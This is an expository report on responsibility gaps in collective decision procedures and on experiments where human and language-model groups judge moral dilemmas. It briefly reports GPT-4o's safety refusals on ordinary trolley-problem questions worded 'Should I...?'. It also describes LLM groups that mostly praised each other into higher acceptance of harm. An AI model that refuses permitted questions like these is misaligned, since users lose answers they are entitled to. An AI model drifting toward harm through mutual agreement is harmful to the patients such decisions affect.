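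If B moves second and can see what A did, the gap shrinks. Under (0,1), B knew that the fish were still safe and killed them, so B is responsible. The gap remains under (1,0) and (1,1). A give-way sign likewise puts drivers in an order, so that after a collision the police can usually identify one who could have avoided it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), which studies a version with three factories and several lakes, calls simultaneous choice probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible.

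In the two remaining cases, A could have kept the outcome out of the gap by holding back, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. A is therefore *second-order responsible*, meaning that it is counterfactually responsible for nobody being responsible for the deaths.

With a third factory, C, which also has 20 kg and moves last, the fish die in seven of the eight possible cases:

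| A | B | C | Responsible agent | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | C | first |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | B | second |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | A | third |

C is responsible in the ordinary sense only if the fish were still safe when its turn came. The other six cases form the first-order gap. In the two cases where A held back and B dumped, B could have avoided that gap by leaving the decision to C. In the four cases where A dumped, B could not have avoided the gap, and A could not have been sure of avoiding it because B might have dumped anyway. These four cases form the *second-order gap*. A could have avoided the second-order gap by holding back, so A is third-order responsible, and the third-order gap is empty.

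### How many orders are enough?

Jiang and Naumov prove this holds in general. If n agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier moves, the n-order gap is empty as long as the agents could have satisfied the constraint.

The proof starts with any sequence of actions that satisfies the constraint and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone before the last agent has followed the sequence, the last agent can satisfy the constraint by following it too, and is first-order responsible for any violation. If everyone before the second-to-last agent has followed the sequence, she can guarantee, by following it herself, that either the constraint holds or the last agent is first-order responsible. If she departs from it, and the result is a violation for which nobody is first-order responsible, she is second-order responsible. Each step back adds at most one order, so n orders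 are enough for n agents.

Closing the gap often takes fewer orders of responsibility than there are agents. Suppose factory A has 20 kg of pollutant and factories B and C have 10 kg each. If A holds back and B and C then kill the fish, B and C are both responsible. If A dumps, A is second-order responsible. The second-order gap is therefore empty, even though there are three factories.

Checking whether d orders are enough for a given procedure can be hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class Π_{2d+1}. The subscript 2d+1 counts the alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" in the question. There are three blocks when d = 1, because a procedure has no gap if, *for every* way the agents might act, either the constraint holds or *there is* an agent with an action that would have secured it *for every* choice by later agents. Each further order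 of responsibility adds one "there is" and one "for every".

*Complete* means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. To show this, Jiang and Naumov imagine a game between two players. The Devil controls the odd-numbered agents and wants to violate the constraint, while the Moralist controls the even-numbered ones and wants to satisfy it. They show how to turn any problem in the class into a procedure that has no d-order gap exactly when the Moralist can win. Checking a procedure for gaps is therefore as hard as solving a game of 2d + 1 moves. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fast method can solve all such games and that extra moves make them harder.

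This needn't be a problem for a small hospital. Five yes-or-no decisions allow only 32 combinations, which someone could check in an afternoon, but forty allow about a trillion. Large automated procedures could well reach that size, and even a procedure with three agents can be hard to check if each has dozens of settings to choose.

### Governors, boards and repeated moves

Suppose factory A dumps, B holds back, and the fish die. Most people would blame A, but A isn't counterfactually responsible, because B might have dumped too, so A couldn't guarantee that the fish would live. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) adds a second form of responsibility that handles such cases better.

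Her example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Under the state's procedure in 2014, a board could either deny a clemency petition or recommend it to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it. If the board denied the petition, nobody was counterfactually responsible for Beach remaining in prison. The board couldn't have guaranteed his release, since the governor might have refused, and the governor never had the chance to decide.

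Shi says that an agent is responsible for *seeing to* an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative. A board that denies the petition meets all three conditions, as does the first factory to dump its 20 kg. Under this definition, somebody is responsible every time the fish die, so the gaps in the table are partly a result of counting only counterfactual responsibility.

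If we count both forms, a procedure with two agents has no gaps for any outcome that wasn't inevitable. With three agents, it can. In December 2014, Montana legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied the petition. The board couldn't have guaranteed that result from the start, since the legislature could have bypassed it. Nobody could have guaranteed Beach's release either. But the legislature would have been responsible for the gap, because passing the bill would have left the decision to the governor alone. (The state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.)

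Shi's agents can act more than once, so her general theorem is weaker. If a procedure has N possible endings, the gap is empty from order N − 1, because each higher-order gap has at least one fewer ending than the one before. For three factories that gives order 7, where Jiang and Naumov's theorem gives order 3. Shi can also check for gaps quickly, in time proportional to the size of the full tree of possible moves. This doesn't conflict with the hardness result, where the input is a short description of the procedure, because the tree doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no choice.

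### Elected dictatorships

An agent is a *dictator* at some point in a procedure if, from then on, she can secure any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. An *elected dictatorship* is a procedure in which every possible path of decisions reaches such a point. The dictator can differ from path to path, and there needn't be an election. For example, suppose a chair sends each case to either the consent officer or the medical officer, who then approves or refuses the treatment alone. The chair isn't a dictator, but the officer who receives the case is.

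According to a 2025 theorem, a yes-or-no procedure in which agents move in turn and see all earlier moves has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, meaning that every path through it reaches a point where one agent can guarantee either verdict. That agent is responsible because she could have prevented the verdict that happened. For the converse, suppose some path never reaches such a dictator. One agent can't have the power to guarantee "yes" while another has the power to guarantee "no", so at any point without a dictator there is a verdict that nobody can guarantee. At the first point on the path where someone can guarantee a verdict, say "yes", nobody can guarantee "no". The agents can then move to "yes" without anyone ever gaining the power to guarantee "no", so nobody could have prevented the result and nobody is responsible for it.

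The theorem concerns responsibility gaps for both verdicts, but a hospital may care much more about one verdict than the other. Suppose a physician and then a consent officer must both approve a treatment. If they wrongly approve it, either could have prevented it by refusing, so there is no gap. If the physician wrongly refuses, nobody could have guaranteed approval, so there is a gap. A hospital that mainly fears treating people without consent can therefore give two people a veto and do without a dictator.

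When two officers each hold a veto, responsibility is diffused, and each may say that the other should have caught the mistake. Naumov and Tao (2025) show in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that avoiding diffusion restricts how a group can decide. If agents move in turn with full knowledge, and no outcome has two responsible agents, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship, however many outcomes are possible. With only two agents, it must be a plain dictatorship, with one agent in charge from the start.

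The proof first simplifies the procedure by merging consecutive moves by the same agent, removing duplicate options, and dropping steps that offer no choice. None of these changes affects what anyone can guarantee or is responsible for (the technical name for this kind of equivalence is *bisimulation*). If the agent who moves last on some path of the smallest version couldn't choose among all the outcomes, then somewhere in the procedure there would be an outcome that both its last mover and some earlier agent could have prevented. They would share responsibility for it, which the theorem rules out. So whoever moves last can choose any outcome, which makes her a dictator.

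With two agents, we can treat such a procedure as a race to become dictator first. One of them must have a winning strategy, and that agent can secure any outcome from the start.

Diffusion of responsibility can occur even in an elected dictatorship. If the US Congress, viewed as a single agent, passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law. But Congress can secure either outcome from the start, by rejecting the bill or by passing it and overriding any veto. This makes Congress a dictator by Naumov and Tao's definition, although they say in their introduction that the procedure isn't an elected dictatorship.

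The theorem does not cover secret ballots. Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote on paper as a way to avoid both diffusion and dictatorship. But with three or more voters, it avoids diffusion only because no voter can guarantee any result, so on the strict definition nobody is responsible for anything the group decides.

### A weaker test for committee votes

When a group votes, it makes more sense to ask whether a voter could have done more to prevent the result than whether her vote changed it. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees hold someone responsible for an outcome if she is capable of responsible action, contributed causally to the outcome, and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. A vote counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual votes sufficient for the result. If a three-member committee decides by majority and all three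 members vote for a treatment, each vote counts as a cause, even though no single vote changed the result.

Gaps in responsibility, which Braham and van Hees call *voids*, can still occur. Suppose two friends forget to agree on where to meet, and one goes to Grand Central Station while the other goes to Café Central. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because for each of them the other place was no more likely to be right.

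Another problem is *fragmentation*, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's vote is tied among Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the committee hiring a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man but not a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

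Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that never produces a void or fragmentation has a dictator. They prefer fragmentation to voids, because a void can let culpable managers escape responsibility. But fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's shares of the blame, and it can make people responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In the 2000 US presidential election, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader mostly disliked George W. Bush far more than Al Gore. On this account they were still responsible for Bush's victory, because voting for Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it.

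The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Almost any set of possible outcomes counts as a feature under its definition, including sets nobody cares about, although the proof doesn't need every such set. The theorem also shows only that some combination of votes causes trouble, and voters may have no reason to expect that combination.

The discursive dilemma is harder to classify. When the premise-based procedure approves a treatment that all three committee members honestly opposed, Pettit would say that none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees answer that each member could have voted "no" on every premise, so there is a void only if we assume that members must vote honestly. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, also judge members by whether they took the most effective action against the result, and work out exactly when such votes leave a void.

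It seems harsh to blame a member of an ethics committee for failing to lie about a patient's prognosis, especially since the lie would stay in the record. But the models leave out another option. Before the committee announced its decision, she could have pointed out that following the procedure would mean approving something everybody in the room thought was wrong.

### The smallest group that could have prevented it

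In the earlier example of three factories with 20 kg each, suppose A holds back while B and then C dump. No single factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live. On the usual account of *group responsibility*, the blame falls on the smallest group that could together have guaranteed this, which here is B and C. They needn't be a group agent of the kind List and Pettit describe, and could be competitors who have never spoken.

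On the higher-order account, only B is responsible, because B could have left the decision to C. Jiang and Naumov see this as an advantage because the victims can hold B alone responsible, whereas B and C could blame each other if they were responsible as a group.

However, C dumped as much as B, and just as freely. C escapes responsibility only because B dumped first. If each owner would have dumped regardless of what the other did, it's hard to see why B alone should pay for restocking the river. Group responsibility seems to fit this case better, though the owners would still have to agree on how to divide the bill.

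Higher-order responsibility doesn't always identify a single person either. Suppose the committee's members vote openly, in the order A, B, C, on a treatment that is in fact wrong. If A and B split, C casts the deciding vote and is responsible if the committee approves the treatment. If A and B both vote "yes", the treatment has a majority and nobody is counterfactually responsible. Either of them could have avoided this gap by voting "no", because any approval would then have depended on C's vote. A and B are therefore both second-order responsible, so each can blame the other.

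### Is that enough for blame?

Under Frankfurt's principle, a person is responsible *only if* he could have done otherwise. This makes the ability to do otherwise a necessary condition for responsibility, but the formal definitions treat the ability to prevent an outcome as a sufficient one. Frankfurt also described cases in which the ability isn't even necessary. Suppose a surgeon operates without consent because he wants to, but a device in his brain, unknown to him, would have made him operate if he had hesitated. He couldn't have avoided operating, but we would still blame him.

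Ignorance can also remove blame. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a stricter notion of responsibility, in which a group is responsible only if it had the power to avoid the outcome at some point and knew it had that power. For example, a hospital director may have had the power to appoint a second consent officer but no way of knowing that the first was about to fall ill.

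People can also have good reasons to leave a gap open. A Montana legislator might have wanted Beach free and still opposed the bill because it would have removed the check on every future governor. Under Shi's theorem, the legislature is responsible for the gap in that case, but it would be strange to call this a fault without looking at the legislators' reasons.

Finally, an institution can formally close a responsibility gap by giving someone a power she can't really use. The medical officer can stop any decision by the unit of AI agents, but she has only 72 seconds for each. Because she has a strategy that would prevent every wrongful treatment, she is counterfactually responsible for all of them. The people who designed her job could say they left no gap, although it would be fairer to blame them than her.

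A similar problem arises if the responsible agent in the model is a machine. The theorems guarantee that some agent on the list is responsible, but not that this agent is fit to take the blame. Shi compares such machines to young children, whose guardians may have to answer for what the children do. If an AI agent wrongly approves a treatment, the hospital can ask who could have prevented the AI agent from being the one responsible. The answer may be the person who put it in charge. She should have to answer for the decision if she knew, or could easily have found out, how often the system made mistakes.

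### What the four positions make of the theorems

These results give defenders of voting little reason to give up ballots. They want a fair decision, and an elected dictatorship gives one person the power they want to share. They can accept Braham and van Hees's weaker test, under which people who vote for a wrongful treatment are responsible even if none of them could have stopped it alone. A secret ballot still makes it hard to find out who voted for the treatment, so a committee that wants to answer to patients has a reason to record how each member voted.

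Defenders of group agency argue that when no individual is responsible for a harm, the group itself should take the blame. Braham and van Hees concede that their theorem could be read as showing the limits of an approach that looks only at individuals. Jiang and Naumov's result weakens the argument, since in their setting somebody is always responsible at some order. But List also worried that the blame on individuals may add up to less than the harm deserves. A third-order failure to assign a task may justify a reprimand, but it probably couldn't justify compensation for almost two hundred deaths on a ferry.

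The theorems are most useful to those who model institutions as layered rules. Shi connects first-order gaps with managers who assign tasks badly, and second-order gaps with leaders who never defined the managers' roles. The managers roughly correspond to the people who apply the rules, and the leaders to the people who make them. However, the formal models describe what agents can do, not what they are supposed to do. If a higher-order norm requires the hospital board to name someone who can answer for every approval, and the board fails to do so, it has broken a rule as well as missed an opportunity, and breaking a rule is a much better ground for blame.

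On the moral-reasons view, power is only part of what matters. Somebody first has to decide that treating this patient was wrong, which the theorems assume. If the minutes show that B warned the committee about the patient's confusion, and that A had no answer but voted for the treatment anyway, the hospital can criticise A for that, even if her vote could not have changed the result.

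## How groups judge moral dilemmas in experiments

In this report so far, the ethics committee's members have mostly made up their minds before meeting. Members of real committees talk before they decide, and the discussion can change what they are willing to approve. Researchers have tested this by giving moral dilemmas to people, and more recently to language models, both alone and in groups.

If three members rate the acceptability of a treatment at 2, 3 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the group settles on 4, it may have only averaged their ratings. If groups whose members average 4 keep settling on 6, discussion is shifting their judgments. Showing that this shift is an improvement would require a standard for what the rating should have been, which most of these experiments lack.

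### Human groups and sacrificial dilemmas

In a *sacrificial dilemma*, people judge whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several others. Utilitarians usually say yes, because more people survive. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, usually say no.

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, gave groups of four or five people sacrificial dilemmas and more everyday ones. Participants judged each case alone, then agreed on a judgment as a group, then judged it alone again. The groups' judgments were more utilitarian than the average of their members' private judgments.

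However, the discussion didn't change what individuals thought. According to the highlights in Marginal Revolution's blog post about the study, *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), people consented to group judgments they didn't necessarily believe. Psychologists call this *normative conformity*. An ethics committee might therefore record a unanimous approval even though several members would still refuse if asked privately.

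Participants were also less stressed after judging in a group, perhaps because sharing a decision makes it less upsetting to endorse harm. Research on individuals partly supports this explanation. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes earlier experiments in which people under stress gave fewer utilitarian answers. In one of them, stress made people more sensitive to moral norms. If lower stress explains the group effect, groups should be less sensitive to norms than individuals.

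Rokosz, Białek and colleagues tested several explanations in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, using the *CNI model*. In this model, a person follows the consequences with probability C. If she doesn't, she follows the moral norm with probability N. If she follows neither, she chooses not to act with probability I. Where acting has the best results but breaks a norm, the probability that she acts is

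C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Where acting has the best results and the norm supports it, the probability is

C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, these come to 44% and 79%. Either raising C to 0.4 or lowering N to 0.2 increases the first figure to 52%. But raising C increases the second figure to 82%, while lowering N reduces it to 66%. Researchers who use both kinds of case can therefore tell someone who cares more about results from someone who cares less about rules.

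Rokosz and colleagues found that groups differed from individuals only in giving more weight to consequences. The groups gave no less weight to norms, and this pattern is hard to reconcile with the stress explanation.

Discussion doesn't always make people more utilitarian. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people from what the researchers call an interdependent culture judged dilemmas in three conditions. The share of utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% by intuition to 43.7% after deliberating alone and 37.0% in a group discussion. More than half of the fall came from deliberating alone. Because everyone answered in all three conditions, some of the rest may also have come from thinking about the dilemmas again. Differences in culture, dilemmas and procedure could all help explain why this result differs from Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami's.

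### Deliberation and majority cycles

Discussion can also change how people's opinions relate to one another. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied this in their 2013 paper *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers a survey, discusses the issues in small groups with briefing materials and experts, and answers the survey again.

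Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't occur if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes them less the farther they are in either direction from that person's favourite. In one study, researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line in this way. The share rose after deliberation, and rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants didn't generally come to agree more about which policy was best.

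The triage policies show how this is possible. No line fits the three members' original rankings, because each policy is somebody's last choice, so none can go in the middle. Suppose discussion persuades member 3, who ranked the policies lottery, sickest, benefit, to swap her last two choices. "Benefit" is now nobody's last choice, so it can go in the middle, and it beats each of the other policies by two votes to one. This removes the cycle, although the members still have three different favourites.

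The study is good evidence that discussion can make majority decisions more coherent. But it compared policy preferences before and after deliberation and did not check moral judgments against correct answers. A prejudice that led everyone to arrange the options in the same way would also remove a cycle.

### Six language models in discussion

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six language models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the act's acceptability from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave ratings as they went. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

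They compared personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms a person, with impersonal ones, in which the harm is less direct. In an example from Keshmirian and colleagues' conference poster, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, but the doctor has no legal way to stop him. In the personal version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the impersonal version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that will end the patient's life.

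Groups gave higher ratings to the harmful acts in personal dilemmas than models did alone. The estimated shift was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in a group. If a model alone had a 30% chance of rating an act above the neutral score of 4, its chance in a group would be about 44%. Pairs and triads shifted by similar amounts, and ratings did not shift significantly in impersonal dilemmas.

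The paper includes a full discussion between two agents about a wartime parent. A doctor who performs fatal experiments will take both of the parent's children unless the parent hands over one of them. The agents rated the acceptability of choosing a child as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
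| Agent 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agents had averaged their opening ratings, they would have ended at 2.5. In the first round, they had already mentioned the most important consideration, that the parent was acting under coercion. Agent 2 added the idea of "moral resilience" in the second. After that, the agents mostly praised and repeated each other's points while the ratings went up. This is only one discussion, but it looks more like mutual encouragement than a search for objections.

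Some of the shift may have come from the procedure. Groups had instructions to aim for consensus, but models working alone did not. Groups also had six rounds to reconsider, while a solo model answered once. The poster describes a control for this, in which a single model repeatedly criticises and revises its own reasoning, but gives no result. The statistical model accounts for differences between dilemmas but not between discussions. Since copies in the same discussion influence each other, the results are probably less certain than the reported errors suggest.

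The models' ratings seem to measure roughly what the researchers intended. When 112 people in the United States judged how utilitarian a sample of the models' arguments was, their judgments had a correlation of 0.58 with the models' own ratings.

### How the models' shift differs from the human one

Keshmirian and colleagues argue that human groups become more utilitarian because they care more about consequences, whereas the reasons vary between models. Their questionnaire separately measures two parts of utilitarian thinking. *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone, including strangers. *Instrumental harm* is willingness to harm someone as a means to a good end. The table gives the estimated shift from solo to group, on the same logarithmic scale. An asterisk marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

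| Model | Moral dilemmas | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | −0.27* | 3.35 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 0.12* | −0.43* |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | −0.77 | 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | −0.23* | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (triads only) | −1.15 | 1.67 |

According to the paper's text, impartial beneficence rose in groups overall, but most of these estimates indicate a decrease. If the signs were reversed by mistake, acceptance of instrumental harm must have fallen, which would be just as hard to reconcile with the main result. If the estimates are correct as printed, most of the groups seem to have become more willing to use people as a means, without becoming more concerned for everyone equally.

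The researchers also used the CNI model's four kinds of dilemma. Across all models, the only significant shift was in the kind where acting both has the best results and respects the norm. They interpret this shift as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in humans. But under the second formula above, a higher N or a lower I would also make action more likely in these cases, so this result alone doesn't establish the cause.

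Results also differed by model. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when doing so led to the best outcome, while QwQ groups favoured the best outcome whether or not it broke a norm. The evidence that ratings changed is much stronger than the evidence about why they changed.

The models' arguments resemble the stress result in humans, at least on the surface. One automated classifier labelled 39% of the solo arguments as mainly expressing disgust, compared with 19% of the group arguments. It labelled 37% of the solo arguments as neutral, compared with 51% of the group arguments. But these labels describe the models' wording, which gives little evidence of whether anything in the models resembles relief.

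### Who is in the group

In further tests reported on the poster, the shift depended on which agents talked to each other. Pairs of the same model became more utilitarian (0.29), pairs of different models became less utilitarian (−0.30), and pairs of models of different sizes shifted furthest towards utilitarianism (1.40).

The researchers also told some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Pairs of deontologists moved towards utilitarianism by 0.377 during their discussion, while mixed pairs moved away from it by 0.323. If the mixed pairs had simply averaged their members' opening views, their average position would not have changed. Whoever chooses a group's members can therefore influence its verdict.

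Keshmirian and colleagues present this partly as good news, because designers could use prompts and the choice of agents to reduce the shift. Adding a dissenter seems sensible if it brings out objections nobody else would raise. But a designer who adds deontologists until the shift disappears has assumed that the solo model's answer was right.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a replication with models released in 2026. Such a replication should use several wordings of each dilemma, because wording can affect the answers. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined a report that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o seemed reluctant to approve, mainly because the question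 "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested gave mostly utilitarian answers.

In the footbridge version, where someone has to push a person to his death to save the others, reasoning models did tend to be more utilitarian, though they often refused to answer. Keshmirian and colleagues' solo and group prompts differed in more than the presence of other agents, so the wording could also account for part of their result.

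### Group statements written by an AI

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using AI to help small groups in the UK deliberate on social and political questions. Members first wrote down their opinions on a question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the system revised it.

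The experiments had 5,734 participants in total, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to become more similar, and a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample had similar results.

The standard of success here was whether members endorsed the statement. That makes sense when the goal is to find common ground, but people could also endorse a statement because it avoids the hard part of the question. For example, a hospital committee could agree that "the patient's wishes matter greatly" and still not know whether to treat her.

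### Combining judgments without discussion

In Tessler and colleagues' study, people wrote and criticised opinions for the group. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with eight language models that did not talk to each other. One of them, GPT-4o mini, first rewrote 42,501 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum as short, neutral summaries. Each model then rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, according to justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

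The method assumes that each case has a hidden answer under each theory, either acceptable or unacceptable. It then works as follows:

1. It starts with a guess about how each model's ratings are spread when the hidden answer is "acceptable" and when it is "unacceptable".
2. It uses these spreads to calculate the probability that each case is acceptable.
3. It uses the probabilities to re-estimate the spreads, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

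A model has more influence if its ratings separate the two answers clearly and consistently. Suppose two models' ratings both centre on 0.9 for acceptable cases and 0.1 for unacceptable ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. If the first rates a new case at 0.7 and the second at 0.2, their average is 0.45, which is slightly closer to "unacceptable". But if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the method gives a probability of about 0.75 that the case is acceptable, because it gives more weight to the model whose ratings vary less.

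However, the hidden answer comes entirely from the models' own ratings. If seven models share a mistake and the eighth is right, the method will probably treat the eighth as unreliable. Four of the eight models came from the Llama family, so they may well share mistakes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim for coherence, not correctness.

They also retrain models that deviate from the consensus. For a model that deviates on deontology, say, they adjust only its internal representation of the word "deontology". If the model then agrees more with the others, they take this as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. But a model could learn a shared prejudice in the same way, so the result only shows that the consensus has a pattern another model can learn.

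Munir and colleagues weighted Reddit comments by the quality of their reasoning, then treated the answers that conflicted least with the weighted comments as correct. In one case, most people excused someone who had called a visitor a creep and slammed the door. Several better-argued comments pointed out that the post described the visitor as autistic. A simple count could have let the majority outweigh this point, but the system changed the verdict to "at fault".

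The number of comments still matters in their system. To illustrate its resistance to mobs, the researchers compare one expert comment of weight 50 with ten poor comments of weight 5 each, but that is a tie, and an eleventh poor comment would outweigh the expert's. They also describe the stricter verdicts as revealing a "more principled moral ground truth", but their evidence supports only the more modest claim they make elsewhere, that the human reviewers who agreed with the system don't provide an unbiased standard.

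### Is a utilitarian shift an improvement?

Someone can approve of a sacrifice because she cares more about the people it saves or because she cares less about the victim. The difference matters even to a utilitarian, who might welcome the finding that groups accept more sacrifices, because someone who has merely become used to harm may also accept it when it helps nobody. Most of the model groups became more accepting of instrumental harm with no clear rise in impartial concern, a combination that falls well short of the utilitarian ideal.

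A better defence of the shift is that discussion might make judgments more consistent. Suppose a solo model objects more to poisoning the patient than to pressing the override, although the patient dies either way. A group that treats the two cases alike may have corrected a bias. A deontologist could agree that consistency is valuable but reply that the group should have achieved it by objecting more to the override, rather than less to the poisoning.

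The same caution applies when discussion moves people away from utilitarianism, as in *Fickle Judgments*. A hospital's preference for deontological verdicts doesn't justify calling that shift progress.

### An experiment to separate improvement from conformity

A useful experiment would need cases in which people with different moral theories can agree that a judgment is mistaken. Researchers could write hospital cases with planted errors. In half, the error would make a harmful treatment look better than it is, for example by counting the same five beneficiaries twice. In the other half, it would make the treatment look worse, for example by leaving out people it would save. A panel with varied moral views would check in advance that all its members accept the corrected answer.

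Suppose individuals get 60% of each half right. If groups merely become more willing to accept harm, they might get 45% right in the first half and 75% in the second, so their overall accuracy would still be 60%. If discussion improves their judgment, they should do better in both halves.

To test for conformity, the researchers could adapt a design from *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), in which one model judges a dilemma, three other agents argue for assigned positions, and the first model judges again. The number of agents assigned to its original side varies from three to none. The new experiment would also vary the quality of the arguments. In some trials, one agent would point out the planted error while two repeated a bad argument. In others, two would point out the error while one defended it. A conformist would side with the majority, while a participant who responds to reasons would side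 with the better argument.

The experiment would need several comparison conditions as well:

- Some participants would revise their answers alone for as many rounds as the groups had, to measure the effect of extra thinking.
- Some would see only the others' ratings, to measure the effect of numbers without reasons.
- Some would see only the arguments, without knowing how many people or agents supported each one.

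Each participant would give a final judgment in private. Participants would return a week later to judge new cases with similar errors, because someone who had only gone along with the group would have learned little she could use alone. The researchers would use several wordings of each case and treat each discussion, rather than each member, as one observation.

They could also include a measure from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which studied people who talked with a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot. The measure uses 20 dilemmas to estimate a person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. If a group got better at finding errors while both inclinations stayed the same, it would have improved without adopting a new moral theory.

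This experiment could show whether discussion helps a committee notice that a nurse's note is missing or that a prognosis is mistaken. But the researchers would have to choose between A's and B's accounts of consent before they could count either answer as an error, so the experiment couldn't show which account is right.

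## What higher-order mathematics adds

Some mathematicians and computer scientists hope that abstract tools can clarify how groups reach judgments, especially tools that operate on functions, rules or whole spaces of preferences. Mathematics can't settle what consent is, and neither can experiments. A sceptic will suspect that these abstract tools only restate familiar results in a language fewer people can read.

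A mathematical tool can answer the sceptic by leading to a new theorem about collective decisions, giving people a procedure they can use, or exposing an assumption they hadn't noticed. An ethics committee doesn't need a tool that does none of these, even if it is elegant.

### A judge who wants to side with the winner

In ordinary game theory, each player has a payoff for every outcome and tries to get the highest one. Selection functions describe goals more generally. If X is the set of choices open to an agent, R the set of possible outcomes, and p the function from X to R that gives the outcome of each choice, a selection function turns p into a choice. Its type is

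(X → R) → X

*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) lets the function return a set of choices, because several may be equally acceptable. Maximisation ("arg max") is a special case, and it describes how the physician who cared only about survival time chose.

Suppose three judges vote on whether to permit a treatment, and the majority decides. Judge 1 wants "permit" and Judge 2 wants "forbid". Judge 3 has no opinion about the treatment and only wants to side with the winner. Her selection function returns every vote x for which p(x) = x, where p(x) is the group's verdict if she votes x. Such an x is a *fixed point* of p. If p has none, she doesn't mind how she votes.

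A combination of votes is an equilibrium if every judge's vote is among those her selection function returns, given how the other two vote. There are eight combinations:

| Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Verdict | Who would rather change her vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permit | permit | permit | permit | nobody |
| permit | permit | forbid | permit | Judges 2 and 3 |
| permit | forbid | permit | permit | nobody |
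| permit | forbid | forbid | forbid | nobody |
| forbid | permit | permit | permit | Judge 2 |
| forbid | permit | forbid | forbid | Judge 1 |
| forbid | forbid | permit | forbid | Judges 1 and 3 |
| forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid | nobody |

Four combinations are equilibria, two for each verdict. In the first and last rows, one judge votes against her own view, but only because her vote makes no difference. In the third and fourth rows, Judges 1 and 2 both vote sincerely, and the verdict is whatever Judge 3 votes for, so either vote puts her on the winning side. She therefore settles a moral question without having a moral view about it. The same could happen on an ethics committee if a junior member mainly wants to agree with her seniors and they disagree with each other.

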